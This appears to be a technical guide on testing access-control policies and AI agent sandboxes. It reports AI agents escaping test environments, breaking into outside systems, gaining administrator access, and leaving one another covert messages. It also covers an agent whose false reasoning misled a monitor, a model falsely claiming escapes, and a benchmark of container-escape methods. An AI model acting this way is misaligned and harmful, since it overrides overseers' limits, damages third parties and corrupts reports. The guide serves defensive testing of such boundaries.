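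*A Fault Model and Mutation Testing of Access Control Policies*, by Martin and Xie, described an early framework for applying mutation testing to policies instead of programs. *A Survey of Access Control Misconfiguration Detection Techniques* (2023) describes later work that used Margrave, a policy-analysis tool, to compare two versions of a policy and find requests that they decide differently. When one version is a mutant of the other, each such request is a test that kills the mutant. *Mutation Analysis for Security* (2013) lists operators that turn a permission into a prohibition or the reverse, and one that changes the default rule, which decides requests that no other rule matches. Layered settings need mutants of the default rule, because the weak and strong properties differ only over actions that M does not mention.

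### How well these methods find faults in policies

Most measurements for access-control policies concern XACML, a standard language in which a policy contains rules and a "combining algorithm" that resolves conflicts between them, much as a merge rule does. Xu, Shrestha and Shen (2018), in *Automated Coverage-Based Testing of XACML Policies*, defined several levels of thoroughness for tests. Rule coverage requires that every rule take effect in at least one test. Decision coverage requires tests in which each rule's conditions evaluate to true, to false and to an error. A stricter standard, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), also requires tests to show that each part of a condition can change the condition's result. They found rule coverage "far from adequate", while MC/DC tests killed at least 97.7% of mutants.

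That success did not extend to every policy. In *Automated Strong Mutation Testing of XACML Policies*, Xu, Shrestha and Shen (2020) used 14 kinds of mutation, including changing the combining algorithm and deleting a rule. They built four new policies by adding rules and more complex expressions to an older one. They then compared tests written for coverage with tests they generated from the mutants. The table gives each method's mutation score, with the number of tests in brackets.

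| Rules in policy | Rule coverage | MC/DC | Generated from mutants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 36.7% (32) | 56.5% (70) | 100% (161) |
| 212 | 27.6% (212) | 51.5% (250) | 100% (701) |
| 312 | 47.8% (312) | 74.2% (631) | 100% (1,261) |
| 612 | 26.0% (612) | 50.5% (650) | 100% (1,901) |

MC/DC tests had done well on earlier policies with up to 1,280 rules, so policy size does not explain their low scores here. All the mutants that survived the MC/DC tests came from four kinds of change: two that stop a rule from ever applying, one that deletes a rule, and one that removes part of a rule's description of the requests it covers. These gaps are serious for a capability boundary because an administrator could easily leave out a denial by mistake.

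A test can exercise a rule without detecting its deletion. Suppose M and U both deny network access. A test that expects a refusal makes M's rule take effect, which satisfies rule coverage, but it would still pass if M's rule were deleted, because U also denies access. To kill a mutant, a request must reach the changed rule, make it behave differently, and thereby change the final decision. Xu and colleagues' 2020 method expresses these three requirements as a logical formula and uses a constraint solver to search for values that satisfy it. This is practical for XACML because its policies contain no loops.

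For the policy with 32 rules, an optimised version of the method that removes duplicate tests killed every mutant with 60 tests, while MC/DC killed 56.5% with 70. Removing the duplicates was slow, however. For the 612-rule policy, the ordinary version produced 1,901 tests in 74 seconds, while the optimised version took about four hours to produce 640.

The researchers derived the tests from the same mutants they used for scoring, so the perfect scores are less impressive than they look. A score of 100% means that the tests can detect any single change of the 14 kinds, but it does not cover requirements missing from the policy or faults in the software that interprets the policy. The method also generates requests without expected answers, so a person still has to decide which of the 1,901 requests the administrator meant to allow.

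The evidence for combinatorial testing is mixed. Xu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which one simple combinatorial method killed between 3% and 100% of mutants, depending on the policy. Another tool, which tried all true-or-false combinations of the attributes named in a policy, killed 75% to 79%. Because scores can vary this much between policies, an engineer should measure the score on the policy in question rather than infer it from the method.

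Property-based tests have no comparable results for layered settings, but recent studies have measured them on ordinary code. *Generating Property-Based Regression Tests from Source Code Semantics* (2026) compared automatically generated property tests with unit tests from EvoSuite, an established test generator for Java. The property tests' mean mutation score was 63.8% on one set of programs, 8.6 percentage points above EvoSuite's, and 48.6% on another, 2.3 points below. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) studied four modules with many handwritten tests and found that property tests killed only 3 of 366 mutants that the handwritten ones had missed, though they killed 6 to 33 times as many mutants per test. Adding a few properties is probably the quickest way for a team with few tests of its merge code to get useful ones, but a team with a thorough suite may gain little.

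### A settings file that did not exist yet

One of the five starting tests concerned a missing file, and a flaw in Claude Code shows that this test can mean two things. OSV's *Claude Code Has Sandbox Escape via Persistent Configuration Injection in settings.json* (2026), an entry in a public software vulnerability database, describes the flaw (CVE-2026-25725).

Claude Code's Linux sandbox was supposed to stop programs inside it from changing the project's settings. It made the personal settings file read-only, but it did not protect the shared settings file if that file did not exist when the session started. The folder for the shared file was writable, so a program in the sandbox could create the file, and Claude Code would apply its contents outside the sandbox after a restart. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.2, and the entry for it appeared on 6 February 2026.

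In the terms of the previous section, this was a failure of integrity rather than of the merge. An ordinary missing-file test, which starts without the shared file and checks that Claude Code falls back on the other levels, could have passed despite the flaw. A test would have caught the flaw if it had started without the file, tried to create it from inside the sandbox, and checked that the attempt was refused.

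A simple table of test cases would have included the missed case. There were two project settings files, and each could be present or absent at startup, which gives four combinations of file and starting state. For each, the sandbox must stop programs inside it from creating, changing or replacing the file. A suite whose sample project always contains both files would cover only half the table, and sample projects tend to be complete because that is convenient for other tests. The engineer should extend the table to every file that can affect the policy and to other starting states, such as a missing folder or a link in place of the file.

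Property-based testing could also have found the flaw, but only if its generator sometimes left files out. The property to test is that no program in the sandbox can change what Claude Code loads the next time it starts.

### A verifier that the tests never exercised

The suite can also contain the right tests but not run the code that matters. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, Leong (2026) reported such a case in his own work after rechecking the logs.

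Leong built a reference monitor for agents that could delete files. Its first check rejected any stored record without a valid signature before the model could read it. Its second check, the verifier, allowed a deletion only with a token, a single-use signed permission that named a tool and a directory and expired after a set time. The original evaluation ran 1,050 trials with three models, and 900 of the trials were attacks. None of the attacks succeeded. The first check stopped 750, the verifier refused 67, and in the other 83 the model never attempted a protected action.

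The log showed that in all 67 refusals the verifier had found no token. The legitimate requests that passed had used only the tools for listing and archiving files, which need no token. The verifier had therefore never allowed anything, and its checks of the directory, the expiry time, the tool's name and single use had never decided a case. A verifier that refused every deletion, or one that accepted any token regardless of its contents, would have produced the same 67 refusals.

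Some tests of the first check had a similar problem. Leong designed 300 trials to see whether the monitor would reject records that were out of date or already used. The monitor rejected all 300, and a rejection looks the same from outside whichever check produces it, but the log recorded every one as a rejection for an invalid signature. The trials therefore did not show whether the checks for age and reuse worked.

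In a separate set of attacks on the directory check, the test decided whether a path was out of bounds by repeating the verifier's own calculation. Any error in that calculation would also appear in the test, so the test could never report a failure. Leong changed the test to treat all 12 paths as out of bounds from the start, and the verifier still refused them, so it had been right about those paths. Of the 473 attacks in the full set, 440 never reached the verifier.

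Leong then rebuilt the main evaluation with 1,350 trials. This time some agents held valid tokens, deletions took place in a real folder, and Leong compared the folder before and after each trial to see what had been deleted. The monitor carried out legitimate deletions in 120 of 150 trials, so the path that allows an action finally ran. Most of the other 30 trials failed because of a limit on the length of one model's output. The models attempted 83 deletions outside the permitted directory, and none succeeded.

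The new trials also exposed a flaw in the old verifier that the original 1,050 trials had not revealed. The verifier compared the text of a path with the permitted directory but did not check whether a symbolic link, a file that points to another location, led elsewhere. Leong ran the old check alongside a corrected one that follows links first. The old check approved all 34 attempts to leave the directory through a symbolic link, all of which the corrected check refused.

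An engineer can guard against tests that pass for the wrong reason by logging the reason for each decision and requiring every reason, including "allowed", to appear in the results. Each refusal test should change only one thing about a permitted request. A test of expiry, for instance, should use a token that is valid except for its date. Mutation testing automates the check by disabling one condition at a time and confirming that a test fails. Removing the expiry check from Leong's first verifier would have changed none of the 1,050 results.

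Even better tests can't catch a harmful action that the specification allows. When an attack named a file inside the permitted directory and the agent held a valid token, the agent deleted the file in 31 of 42 trials. The verifier applied its rules correctly, so a test against those rules would pass even though the deletion was unwanted.

### What coverage does not show

Code coverage is the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests execute. It is easy to measure, and a low figure means that the tests leave much of the code unchecked. A coverage report on Leong's first verifier would probably have revealed the problem.

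An engineer can conclude much less from a high coverage figure. *Ockhamareto* (2026), a paper on training models to write unit tests, points out that coverage does not establish that anything has "meaningfully checked" the behaviour of the executed code. A test that calls the merge function and ignores the result still counts towards coverage. *Etna* (2026), which describes a platform for comparing property-based testing tools, rejects coverage as a measure because higher coverage doesn't always mean finding more bugs. It uses mutants instead, which its developers choose by hand to ensure that each one violates the property under test. Coverage also measures only code that exists. If nobody has written the code to protect a missing settings file, the tests can run every line without revealing the omission.

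A test can execute a faulty line and check the result but still miss the fault if its input doesn't expose it. *Teralizer* (2025) gives the example of a function that should return the absolute value of a number, in which a programmer has written the condition "x equals 0" instead of "x is at least 0". A test with the input 0 runs the faulty condition and still gets the correct answer, 0, while a test with the input 5 gets −5 and exposes the fault.

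The same thing happened on a much larger scale in FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing program. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in April that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 16-year-old flaw in a line of FFmpeg code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the problem.

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) described a security flaw in the video software FFmpeg in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. FFmpeg divides each video frame into numbered slices and keeps a table of which slice owns each part of the picture. It uses the number 65,535 to mean "no slice", which works for ordinary videos because they have only a handful of slices per frame. But the program set no upper limit on the slice count, so in a frame with enough slices, a real slice would receive that number. FFmpeg would then treat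 an empty position as part of the picture and write outside the memory reserved for it. The confusion over the marker dates from 2003, and a rewrite in 2010 turned it into a security flaw, which FFmpeg's developers have now fixed.

For this fault, five million executions with small slice numbers tested little more than a single execution would have. Engineers usually look for such faults by testing values at and around each limit. For merged settings, these would include an empty list, a duplicate rule, and the longest list or path that the harness accepts. Leong found a similar fault in his monitor. A record dated in the future had a negative age, so it passed the check that it was not too old. But engineers can test a limit only after noticing that it exists, and according to Carlini and colleagues, every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed the slice-number fault. Mythos Preview had both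 the source code and the running program, and it usually read the code for possible flaws, then ran the program to confirm them.

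## Checking the environment that is actually running

Tests of a harness usually run on a developer's computer or a build server. The agent runs on another machine, with its own network rules, shared folders, passwords and supporting services, and people often set these up separately from the code. A correct harness can therefore run in a sandbox whose network somebody forgot to close. In 2026, AI agents at Anthropic and OpenAI reached the internet from test environments that the companies believed were closed.

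### Probes from inside the sandbox

The most direct way to check that a network is closed is to try to use it. An engineer starts a sandbox exactly as the agent's would start, with the same files, user account and network, and runs a small script, called a probe, in place of the agent. The probe attempts actions that the specification forbids, and every attempt must fail. Running the probe from an administrator's account or a neighbouring machine would test a different environment.

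To check the network, the probe tries to reach an outside server that the engineer controls. It should try the server's name and its numeric address, both versions of the internet protocol, and any proxy listed in the sandbox's settings, because a firewall rule that covers one of these may miss another. The engineer then reads both the probe's output and the server's log. If a firewall blocks only replies, the probe will report a failure even though its message arrived, and an outgoing message is enough to leak a password. The probe should also try a connection that must succeed, such as the one to the model. Otherwise a misspelt address or a missing network tool would look like a closed network.

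To check file access, the engineer puts a harmless marker file in each place the agent must not read, and the probe tries to read it. The probe also tries to change the administrator's settings and to create settings files that do not exist yet, which Claude Code's Linux sandbox once failed to prevent. The engineer then inspects the real files from outside the sandbox, because a write that appears to succeed inside it may have changed only a temporary copy.

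These attempts cover only the places the engineer thought of, so the probe should also list every folder the sandbox shares with its host machine, note which ones it can write to, and look for credentials in environment variables, configuration files and the service that gives cloud machines their access tokens. The engineer then compares the results with a short list of what the agent needs. Anything extra is a fault, even if nobody yet knows how an agent could misuse it.

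The engineer has to find out what each credential on the list opens, because a password may give the agent access to machines that the sandbox's network rules don't cover. It is better to leave credentials out of the sandbox altogether. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) advises outside testers to connect the sandbox only to the model's API, the interface through which programs call the model, and to keep the API keys outside. A program outside the sandbox can add the key to each request before it reaches the model, so the agent never holds the key.

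### An open network that few transcripts revealed

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes evaluations in which a model had to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access. But because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that had built the environment, the internet was available and neither company knew. Models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

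Anthropic discovered this in July by searching the transcripts of 141,006 runs. It found six affected runs in three incidents, or one run in 23,501. Before then, it had generally used automated tools to review only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the runs had ended. The six runs show how little such a sample can reveal. If a reviewer draws 1,000 of the transcripts at random, the chance that none of them comes from an affected run is about

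(1 − 6/141,006)^1000 ≈ 0.96.

The sample would include no affected runs about 96% of the time. The reviewer would need to draw about 55,000 transcripts to have a 95% chance of including at least one. A single connection attempt from an affected machine would have revealed the open path before any model used it.

This calculation treats the runs as interchangeable, but four of the six came from the same exercise, and a misconfiguration belongs to an environment rather than to a single run. A reviewer who read a few transcripts from every exercise might have done better than one who sampled at random. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer would recognise an affected run. Other runs may have had the same access without leaving any sign, because a transcript, unlike a probe, reveals an open network only if the model uses it.

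The July search covered only runs in which Anthropic believed a model could have reached the internet, so it missed a set of transcripts from other runs that also turned out to have access. In September Anthropic reported a fourth incident among them, from January, which brought the total to seven runs. By then it had widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to a model for review. This found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Probes could not have replaced that search, because they can't show what agents have already done. But a probe takes minutes, and using one in January could have revealed an open network about six months before anyone at Anthropic noticed one.

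Anthropic says that checking every path to the internet before the evaluations and monitoring the logs during them would have helped reveal the problem sooner. It adds that both companies could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Network logs are particularly useful here because they record a connection regardless of how the model describes it.

The exercises had other faults that a check of the running environment could have caught. In one, the fictional target company had the same name as a real website. The probe could have looked up every name in the scenario and reported any that led to a public address. In another, the practice machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, during a run, and the model began to look for its target elsewhere. The affected runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so the engineer needed to check both that the target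 was there at the start and how long it would stay available.

### What a permitted service can reach

A probe that ran only on the agent's own machine would have been certain to expose the open network in only one of Anthropic's first three incidents, where the agent's container had a direct connection to the internet. In another, the agent's machine could reach the exercise's target machines, which could reach the internet. In the remaining incident, the agent found credentials inside the exercise that gave it access.

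If the sandbox can reach a service and the service can reach the internet, the agent may be able to reach the internet through the service. This is called transitive access. To trace it, the engineer maps every machine and service the sandbox can contact, including those that a credential inside the sandbox opens. The engineer then does the same for each of those, until no new ones turn up. Each machine that an agent could use as a relay needs its own connection probe.

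This matters even when the sandbox has no direct connection to the internet. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its models had got out of a test environment in which their only permitted network path was to a service for installing software packages. The service ran a program called Artifactory inside OpenAI's network, which downloaded packages from the internet and passed them to the sandboxes. Agents used flaws in Artifactory to send other requests through it, and then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. JFrog, which makes Artifactory, confirmed that the flaws were previously unknown and released a fix.

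OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company had "tested and validated" the sandbox. The sandbox could have passed a test of direct internet connections and still let an agent out. On 9 July, according to OpenAI's technical report, the outbound network controls blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet, and the agent then got out through Artifactory.

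| Incident | Path to the internet | Where a connection probe had to run |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real company with the target's name | Directly from the agent's container | In the container |
| Anthropic, target that shut down | Through the exercise's target machines | On the target machines |
| Anthropic, credentials in the exercise | Through access that the credentials gave | From wherever the credentials led |
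| OpenAI | Through the package service | On the package service's machine |

Routine probes would not reliably have found the unknown flaws in Artifactory. But the engineer can find the path out of the sandbox without knowing the flaw, by assuming that an agent has taken complete control of the service and checking what it could then reach. If a probe on the service's own machine can connect to any address on the internet, the sandbox is offline only as long as nobody finds a way to misuse the service. That makes the service part of the trusted base, and the engineer has to decide whether a large program written by another company belongs there.

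One alternative is to download the necessary packages in advance and give the sandbox a read-only copy on a machine with no outbound connection. This is less convenient because somebody has to add each package that a task turns out to need.

Permitted services can also connect sandboxes that should be separate. OpenAI had given many workloads the same Artifactory credential. Starting in May, agents in different runs used it to leave messages for one another, without needing to exploit a flaw. To test for this, an engineer can start two sandboxes, write a marker from one through each permitted service, and try to read it from the other. If any read succeeds, the runs are not isolated, regardless of the sandboxes' firewall rules.

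OpenAI's repairs in early July left Artifactory connected to the internet. After agents had gained administrator control of the service and overloaded it, OpenAI took it offline, removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable routes it knew of and restricted the requests that agents could make. Evaluations resumed on 7 July. A probe from Artifactory's machine that morning would presumably have reached the internet. On 8 July, agents did so through a different, previously unknown flaw in the service. OpenAI later removed Artifactory from that environment.

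### Verifying isolation before every run

Anthropic now advises testers to run cybersecurity evaluations without internet access by default and to verify the configuration before every evaluation begins. It says it follows the same practices internally.

Checking a standard environment once is not enough, because different runs can have different settings. In OpenAI's research environment, the network rules varied by dataset and workload. Some runs had no internet access, while others could use a browser or install packages. A successful check of one configuration was therefore weak evidence about the others. Engineers also have to check again whenever someone changes the environment.

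The simplest way to apply the rule is to build the probes into the program that launches the runs:

1. The launcher creates the sandbox and its supporting machines, but does not start the agent.
2. It runs the probes from the sandbox and from each machine that the agent is allowed to reach.
3. It compares the results with the specification for this particular run, including the connections that must succeed.
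4. It starts the agent only if every result matches. A probe that crashes or returns nothing counts as a failure.
5. It saves the results with the run's log, so that a reviewer can later see what the launcher checked.

The launcher has to fail closed because people under pressure to finish a run can find reasons to continue. An internal team at OpenAI saw instances of disallowed internet access in late May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to an evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that it didn't need to be stopped. OpenAI had evidence of a broken boundary weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion, but no rule required the runs to be stopped.

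A probe also checks the environment only at the moment it runs. During a 30-hour run, a target can shut down or an administrator can change a firewall rule, so the launcher should repeat the quick checks while the agent works. Anthropic has added a classifier that monitors runs for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asks testers to have the model try to escape under close supervision before the run, which can reveal weaknesses that a fixed list of probes would miss.

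Under the same guidance, testers should tell the model "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access." Anthropic's original prompts made a factual claim about the environment that nobody had checked. An instruction still applies if the network turns out to be open, but it works only if the model obeys, so it cannot replace the probe.

### Independent layers

Anthropic concluded that its evaluations had depended mostly on one safeguard, a correctly configured environment. When that configuration was wrong, nothing else prevented the connections.

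OpenAI's remedy is to give high-risk workloads two separate layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one at the cluster, the group of machines on which the sandboxes run. If someone opens the sandbox's network by mistake, the cluster's controls should still block the connection.

Suppose that each layer is wrongly open in 1% of runs. If the failures are independent, both layers are open in 0.01% of runs. If instead half of each layer's failures come from a mistake in a template that generates the rules for both, that mistake opens both layers in 0.5% of runs, about 50 times as often as in the independent case. These numbers are illustrative, and a capable agent searches for openings rather than meeting them at random. Similar reasoning still applies, because an agent that finds one flaw gets out only if the flaw defeats both layers.

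Layers can share a cause of failure in several ways that a diagram of the network would not show.

Two security layers may contain the same exception. A second firewall around OpenAI's sandboxes would not by itself have prevented the July escape, because it too would have had to let them use the package service. The additional layer would have had to limit what the package service could reach. OpenAI's plan includes such limits. The company is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes can use, and it prohibits high-risk workloads from having internet access, even indirectly through another service. Those workloads may still use a service that supplies cached internet content for specific tasks, so engineers need to ask the same questions about that service that they should have asked about Artifactory.

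The same person or account may control both the sandbox rules and the firewall. On 19 July, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's clusters, obtained credentials and used them to create new public entry points to its network. An intruder with that much access may be able to switch off a firewall as easily as a sandbox rule. OpenAI is therefore adding controls to prevent workloads and compromised services from changing their own network boundaries.

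The people who configure both layers may also share a misunderstanding. Anthropic and Irregular misunderstood each other about internet access, and neither knew that the network was open. If they had added a second firewall under the same misunderstanding, they might have left it open too. A written specification that both companies had agreed on would have addressed the misunderstanding, and so would a probe that Anthropic ran itself.

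Engineers can test whether the layers work separately. If a probe fails with both in place, the result does not reveal which of them refused the connection, and one may have been open for months. The engineer can make a copy of the environment that contains no agent and no real data, then switch off one layer at a time:

| Sandbox controls | Cluster controls | Correct result | Meaning of any other result |
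|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | Refused | Neither layer is blocking the connection |
| Off | On | Refused | The cluster controls do not work alone |
| On | Off | Refused | The sandbox controls do not work alone |
| Off | Off | Connected | The probe is faulty, or something else is blocking it |

This test can reveal a layer that does nothing, but it does not show that the two layers are independent. To check their independence, the engineer has to trace where each layer gets its rules, what software it runs on and who can change it.

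Monitoring adds a layer that detects breaches instead of preventing them, but it can fail for the same reason as the other layers. Anthropic tested one of its monitors, a model that reviews transcripts after a run, on the incident in which the agent had used credentials from the exercise. In its written reasoning, the agent repeatedly and wrongly stated that the internet it had reached was simulated, which misled the monitor as well. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the agent's actions when it could see this reasoning, and about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results.

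Removing the reasoning does not work in every case. In the incident where the target had shut down, Anthropic found that the monitor would probably have missed the attack if the agent had not written that it had caused harm. A firewall log avoids both problems because it records where each connection went without relying on the agent's account.

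## Testing the boundary with AI agents that try to cross it

An engineer can put a capable AI agent inside the sandbox and tell it to get out, to look for openings that a list of probes would miss. Anthropic has used its models to look for weaknesses in its own sandboxes since it developed Claude Mythos Preview. In August 2026 it asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to run such a trial before each evaluation.

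### Setting up an escape trial

The engineer first chooses which boundary to test. Suppose a coding agent works in a container, which separates its programs from the rest of the machine but shares the machine's kernel, the core of the operating system. A trial could test the boundary between the container and its host, the boundary between the container and the internet, or the protection of the administrator's settings. Each needs its own trial because the agent stops at its first success.

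The container then goes inside a second sandbox, such as a virtual machine, which simulates a whole computer with its own kernel. An agent that escapes the container ends up in a machine that holds nothing of value and has no internet connection. The outer sandbox has to be stronger than the container. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) points out that an agent asked to find a subtle flaw in a well-checked program may find it easier to escape the test environment. If an agent escaped the outer sandbox during a trial, the engineer would have a real incident to deal with and no measurement of the boundary.

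Each test needs a harmless signal that the agent has crossed the boundary, and the agent must not be able to fake it. Testers usually put a file containing a random string on the host. An agent that returns the string must have crossed the boundary, and reading the file does no damage. For the internet boundary, the signal could be a message arriving at a dummy server inside the outer sandbox. For the administrator's settings, it could be a changed line in a copy of the settings file.

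The engineer also sets a budget of time, attempts and tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). The budget should at least match what the agent will have in real use, because a one-hour trial is a poor test of an agent that will work for 30 hours. The engineer should record the budget with the result.

Under Anthropic's guidance, the model first analyses the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses without attacking anything. The tester then tells it to try to escape, and to stop and report if it succeeds. Without the instruction to stop, an agent that escaped one sandbox might reasonably try to escape the next. Because the agent may ignore this instruction, Anthropic also asks for close human supervision, no internet access and, ideally, the second sandbox. Anthropic advises testers to carry out these trials "at length" before starting an evaluation, because an evaluation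 can involve thousands of runs.

A released model may refuse to attack a sandbox, which would teach the tester nothing about the sandbox, so the trial requires a model that will try. If a monitor blocks escape attempts, it is better to run the trial both with and without it, as with layers of network isolation.

Anthropic also asks testers to confirm that the evaluation's tasks can be solved. An agent given an impossible task will often look for another way to complete it, which is in effect an unplanned, unsupervised escape test.

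### A benchmark of container escapes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built SandboxEscapeBench with the University of Oxford to measure how well agents can escape from containers. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark's 18 tasks. Each task is a container to which the researchers added a known type of weakness. Four tasks involve the software that manages groups of containers, eight involve the software that runs a container, and six involve the kernel.

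Each container runs inside a virtual machine that holds the secret string. The researchers give the agent a command shell in the container and tell it to escape, but they don't tell it what the weakness is. One expert rated the tasks from 1 to 5 by how long a security professional would need, and two others rated them separately as a check. The researchers also ran a reference solution for each task to confirm that the task was possible.

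The agents had no search tool, but the containers could reach the internet, which departs from Anthropic's later guidance. AISI has since tightened its controls on internet access after an incident in a different evaluation, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

Each model had five runs at each task, or 90 runs per model. The researchers first tested nine models with 2.5 million tokens per run, then newer ones with 100 million. The table gives some of the results. Its last three rates are calculated from the number of failed runs that Marchand and colleagues report for each model.

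| Model | Tokens per run | Runs that escaped |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.5 million | 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5 million | 18% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5 million | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 49% |
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 66% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 84% |

In the first group, the large models usually escaped at difficulty levels 1 and 2, where the weakness was typically a configuration mistake common in real systems. At level 3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each escaped in 40% of runs (95% confidence interval: 26% to 56%). Neither escaped at levels 4 and 5. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, a summary of these early results, estimated that the hardest tasks would take an experienced professional one to two hours. Mythos Preview later solved every task at least once in its five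 runs.

These success rates are for containers with a security hole, and they show how little protection a container offers once somebody has made a mistake with it. Marchand and colleagues warn against reading them as the chance that an agent will escape from a patched and carefully configured sandbox. They recommend treating an ordinary container run with Docker, the most common container software, as insufficient by default.

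In all 14 of Mythos Preview's failed runs, and in 20 of Claude Opus 4.6's 31, the agent crashed its own sandbox while attacking it and could not continue. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure to escape because, in real use, it would attract attention and end the agent's run. That is fair for a single agent, but a company with thousands of runs may restart crashed sandboxes automatically and give the next agent a fresh attempt. An engineer testing a real boundary should report crashes separately, since they cut short the agent's attempt to escape.

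Some models hardly tried to escape. GPT-5.2 gave up before using its budget in 92% of its failures, while Claude Opus 4.5 never did. GPT-5.2 also refused four of the 18 tasks in its first reply, and about 46% of its runs contained a refusal at some point, often a demand for proof of authorisation. This may partly explain why it scored so far below the older GPT-5. A low escape rate can therefore reflect unwillingness as well as inability. Other benchmarks measure willingness more directly. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes one, RedCode, which tests whether agents will run or write risky code in more than 4,000 cases.

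The secret string was also useful for checking the agent's claims. DeepSeek-R1 falsely claimed success in 87% of its failed runs and submitted an average of 21 wrong strings per run. A tester who relied on its reports would have recorded dozens of false escapes.

### Model strength and budget

The newer models had 40 times as many tokens as the older ones, so the improvement in the table comes from both better models and larger budgets, and the totals don't show how much each contributed. Budget alone makes a large difference. Among the first nine models, each tenfold increase in tokens raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Many runs cost only about a dollar, so an attacker or an uncontrolled agent could afford to keep trying.

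That smooth trend is an average over many kinds of weakness. For some tasks, successful runs all used a similar number of tokens, as if the agent needed a minimum amount of work to succeed. Cutting the budget below that amount would produce repeated failures, and doubling it might produce repeated escapes. For other tasks, successful runs varied widely in length, which suggests that luck played a larger part and that many short attempts might work as well as one long one. An engineer who doesn't know what kind of flaw the sandbox has should split the budget between long runs and many short ones. Marchand and colleagues state that finding no escapes at a given budget does not rule out a vulnerability.

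Model strength can change just as quickly. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. If a developer had tested a container at Christmas 2025 with the best model available, and the model could not exploit the level 4 and 5 weaknesses, that result would have held for about four months.

A trial's result can also depend on who runs it. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the capabilities the company observed in OpenAI's model "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". But in OpenAI's expert-led tests, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser, escaped its sandbox and ran commands on the host. The two results need not conflict, because the targets and the help the model had were probably different.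 Still, someone who had seen only Irregular's result might have wrongly concluded that Astra could not break out of a hardened browser.

### How much a clean result rules out

Suppose an engineer runs n trials and the agent never escapes. If each trial is independent and has the same probability p of an escape, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)^n. A high value of p would make such a result unlikely. The 95% upper bound is the value at which the chance of n clean trials falls to 5%:

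(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For very small n the approximation is poor, so the table uses the exact equation.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on escape rate | Escapes in 100,000 runs at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 45,000 |
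| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 |

The first row applies to the benchmark. A model that failed all five runs at a task could still have had a true success rate as high as 45% on it.

A thousand trials without an escape are still compatible with 300 escapes in 100,000 runs, a number of runs that a large developer can easily reach. The true rate may be much lower than the bound, or zero. But if it is one in 10,000, a thousand trials would show no escapes about 90% of the time, and 100,000 real runs would include about ten.

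More trials lower the bound, but slowly. At a dollar each, a thousand trials cost $1,000 and 300,000 cost $300,000. Longer runs with a stronger model would cost much more.

### Why the bound fails against an agent that searches

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent and that future runs will have the same escape rate as the trials. It works well for a process like light bulb manufacturing, where tomorrow's bulbs are made the same way as the ones tested today. Neither assumption is safe when an agent tests a boundary by looking for a way through it.

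Trials can be less independent than they look. Suppose the engineer runs 100 trials on each of ten sandbox configurations. A configuration mistake affects every trial on that configuration, so the hundredth trial adds little if the first 99 would have found the mistake. The engineer therefore has a sample of ten, rather than 1,000, for estimating the share of configurations with a flaw, and the upper bound on that share is about 26%.

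When one model is run repeatedly with one prompt, it will tend to look in the same places each time. Even if the runs are independent and the bound on the escape rate is correct for that model, prompt and budget, the bound can't be carried over to a model that looks elsewhere, or to the same model with ten times the tokens. The escape rate depends on the agent as well as the sandbox. For example, results went from no escapes at levels 4 and 5 to at least one escape on every task, though the weaknesses in the containers had not changed.

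One agent's discovery of an escape path can also raise the escape rate for every later run. At one escape per 10,000 runs, 100,000 runs produce about ten escapes if agents never learn from each other. But if the first agent to escape can leave instructions, nearly all the later runs, perhaps 90,000, could use the same path. Something similar happened at OpenAI, where agents shared credentials and tools through their Artifactory messages.

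Marchand and colleagues have some evidence on how much such instructions would help. They repeated the tasks after telling the agent what the weakness was. At budgets below 100,000 tokens, the hint greatly sped up both GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. With larger budgets, it roughly doubled Opus's success on hard tasks but made little difference to GPT-5. For some models, then, most of the difficulty is in finding the flaw, and one agent's discovery can remove that difficulty for others. An engineer can test this case by giving the agent a hint about a suspected weakness or letting it read notes from earlier trials.

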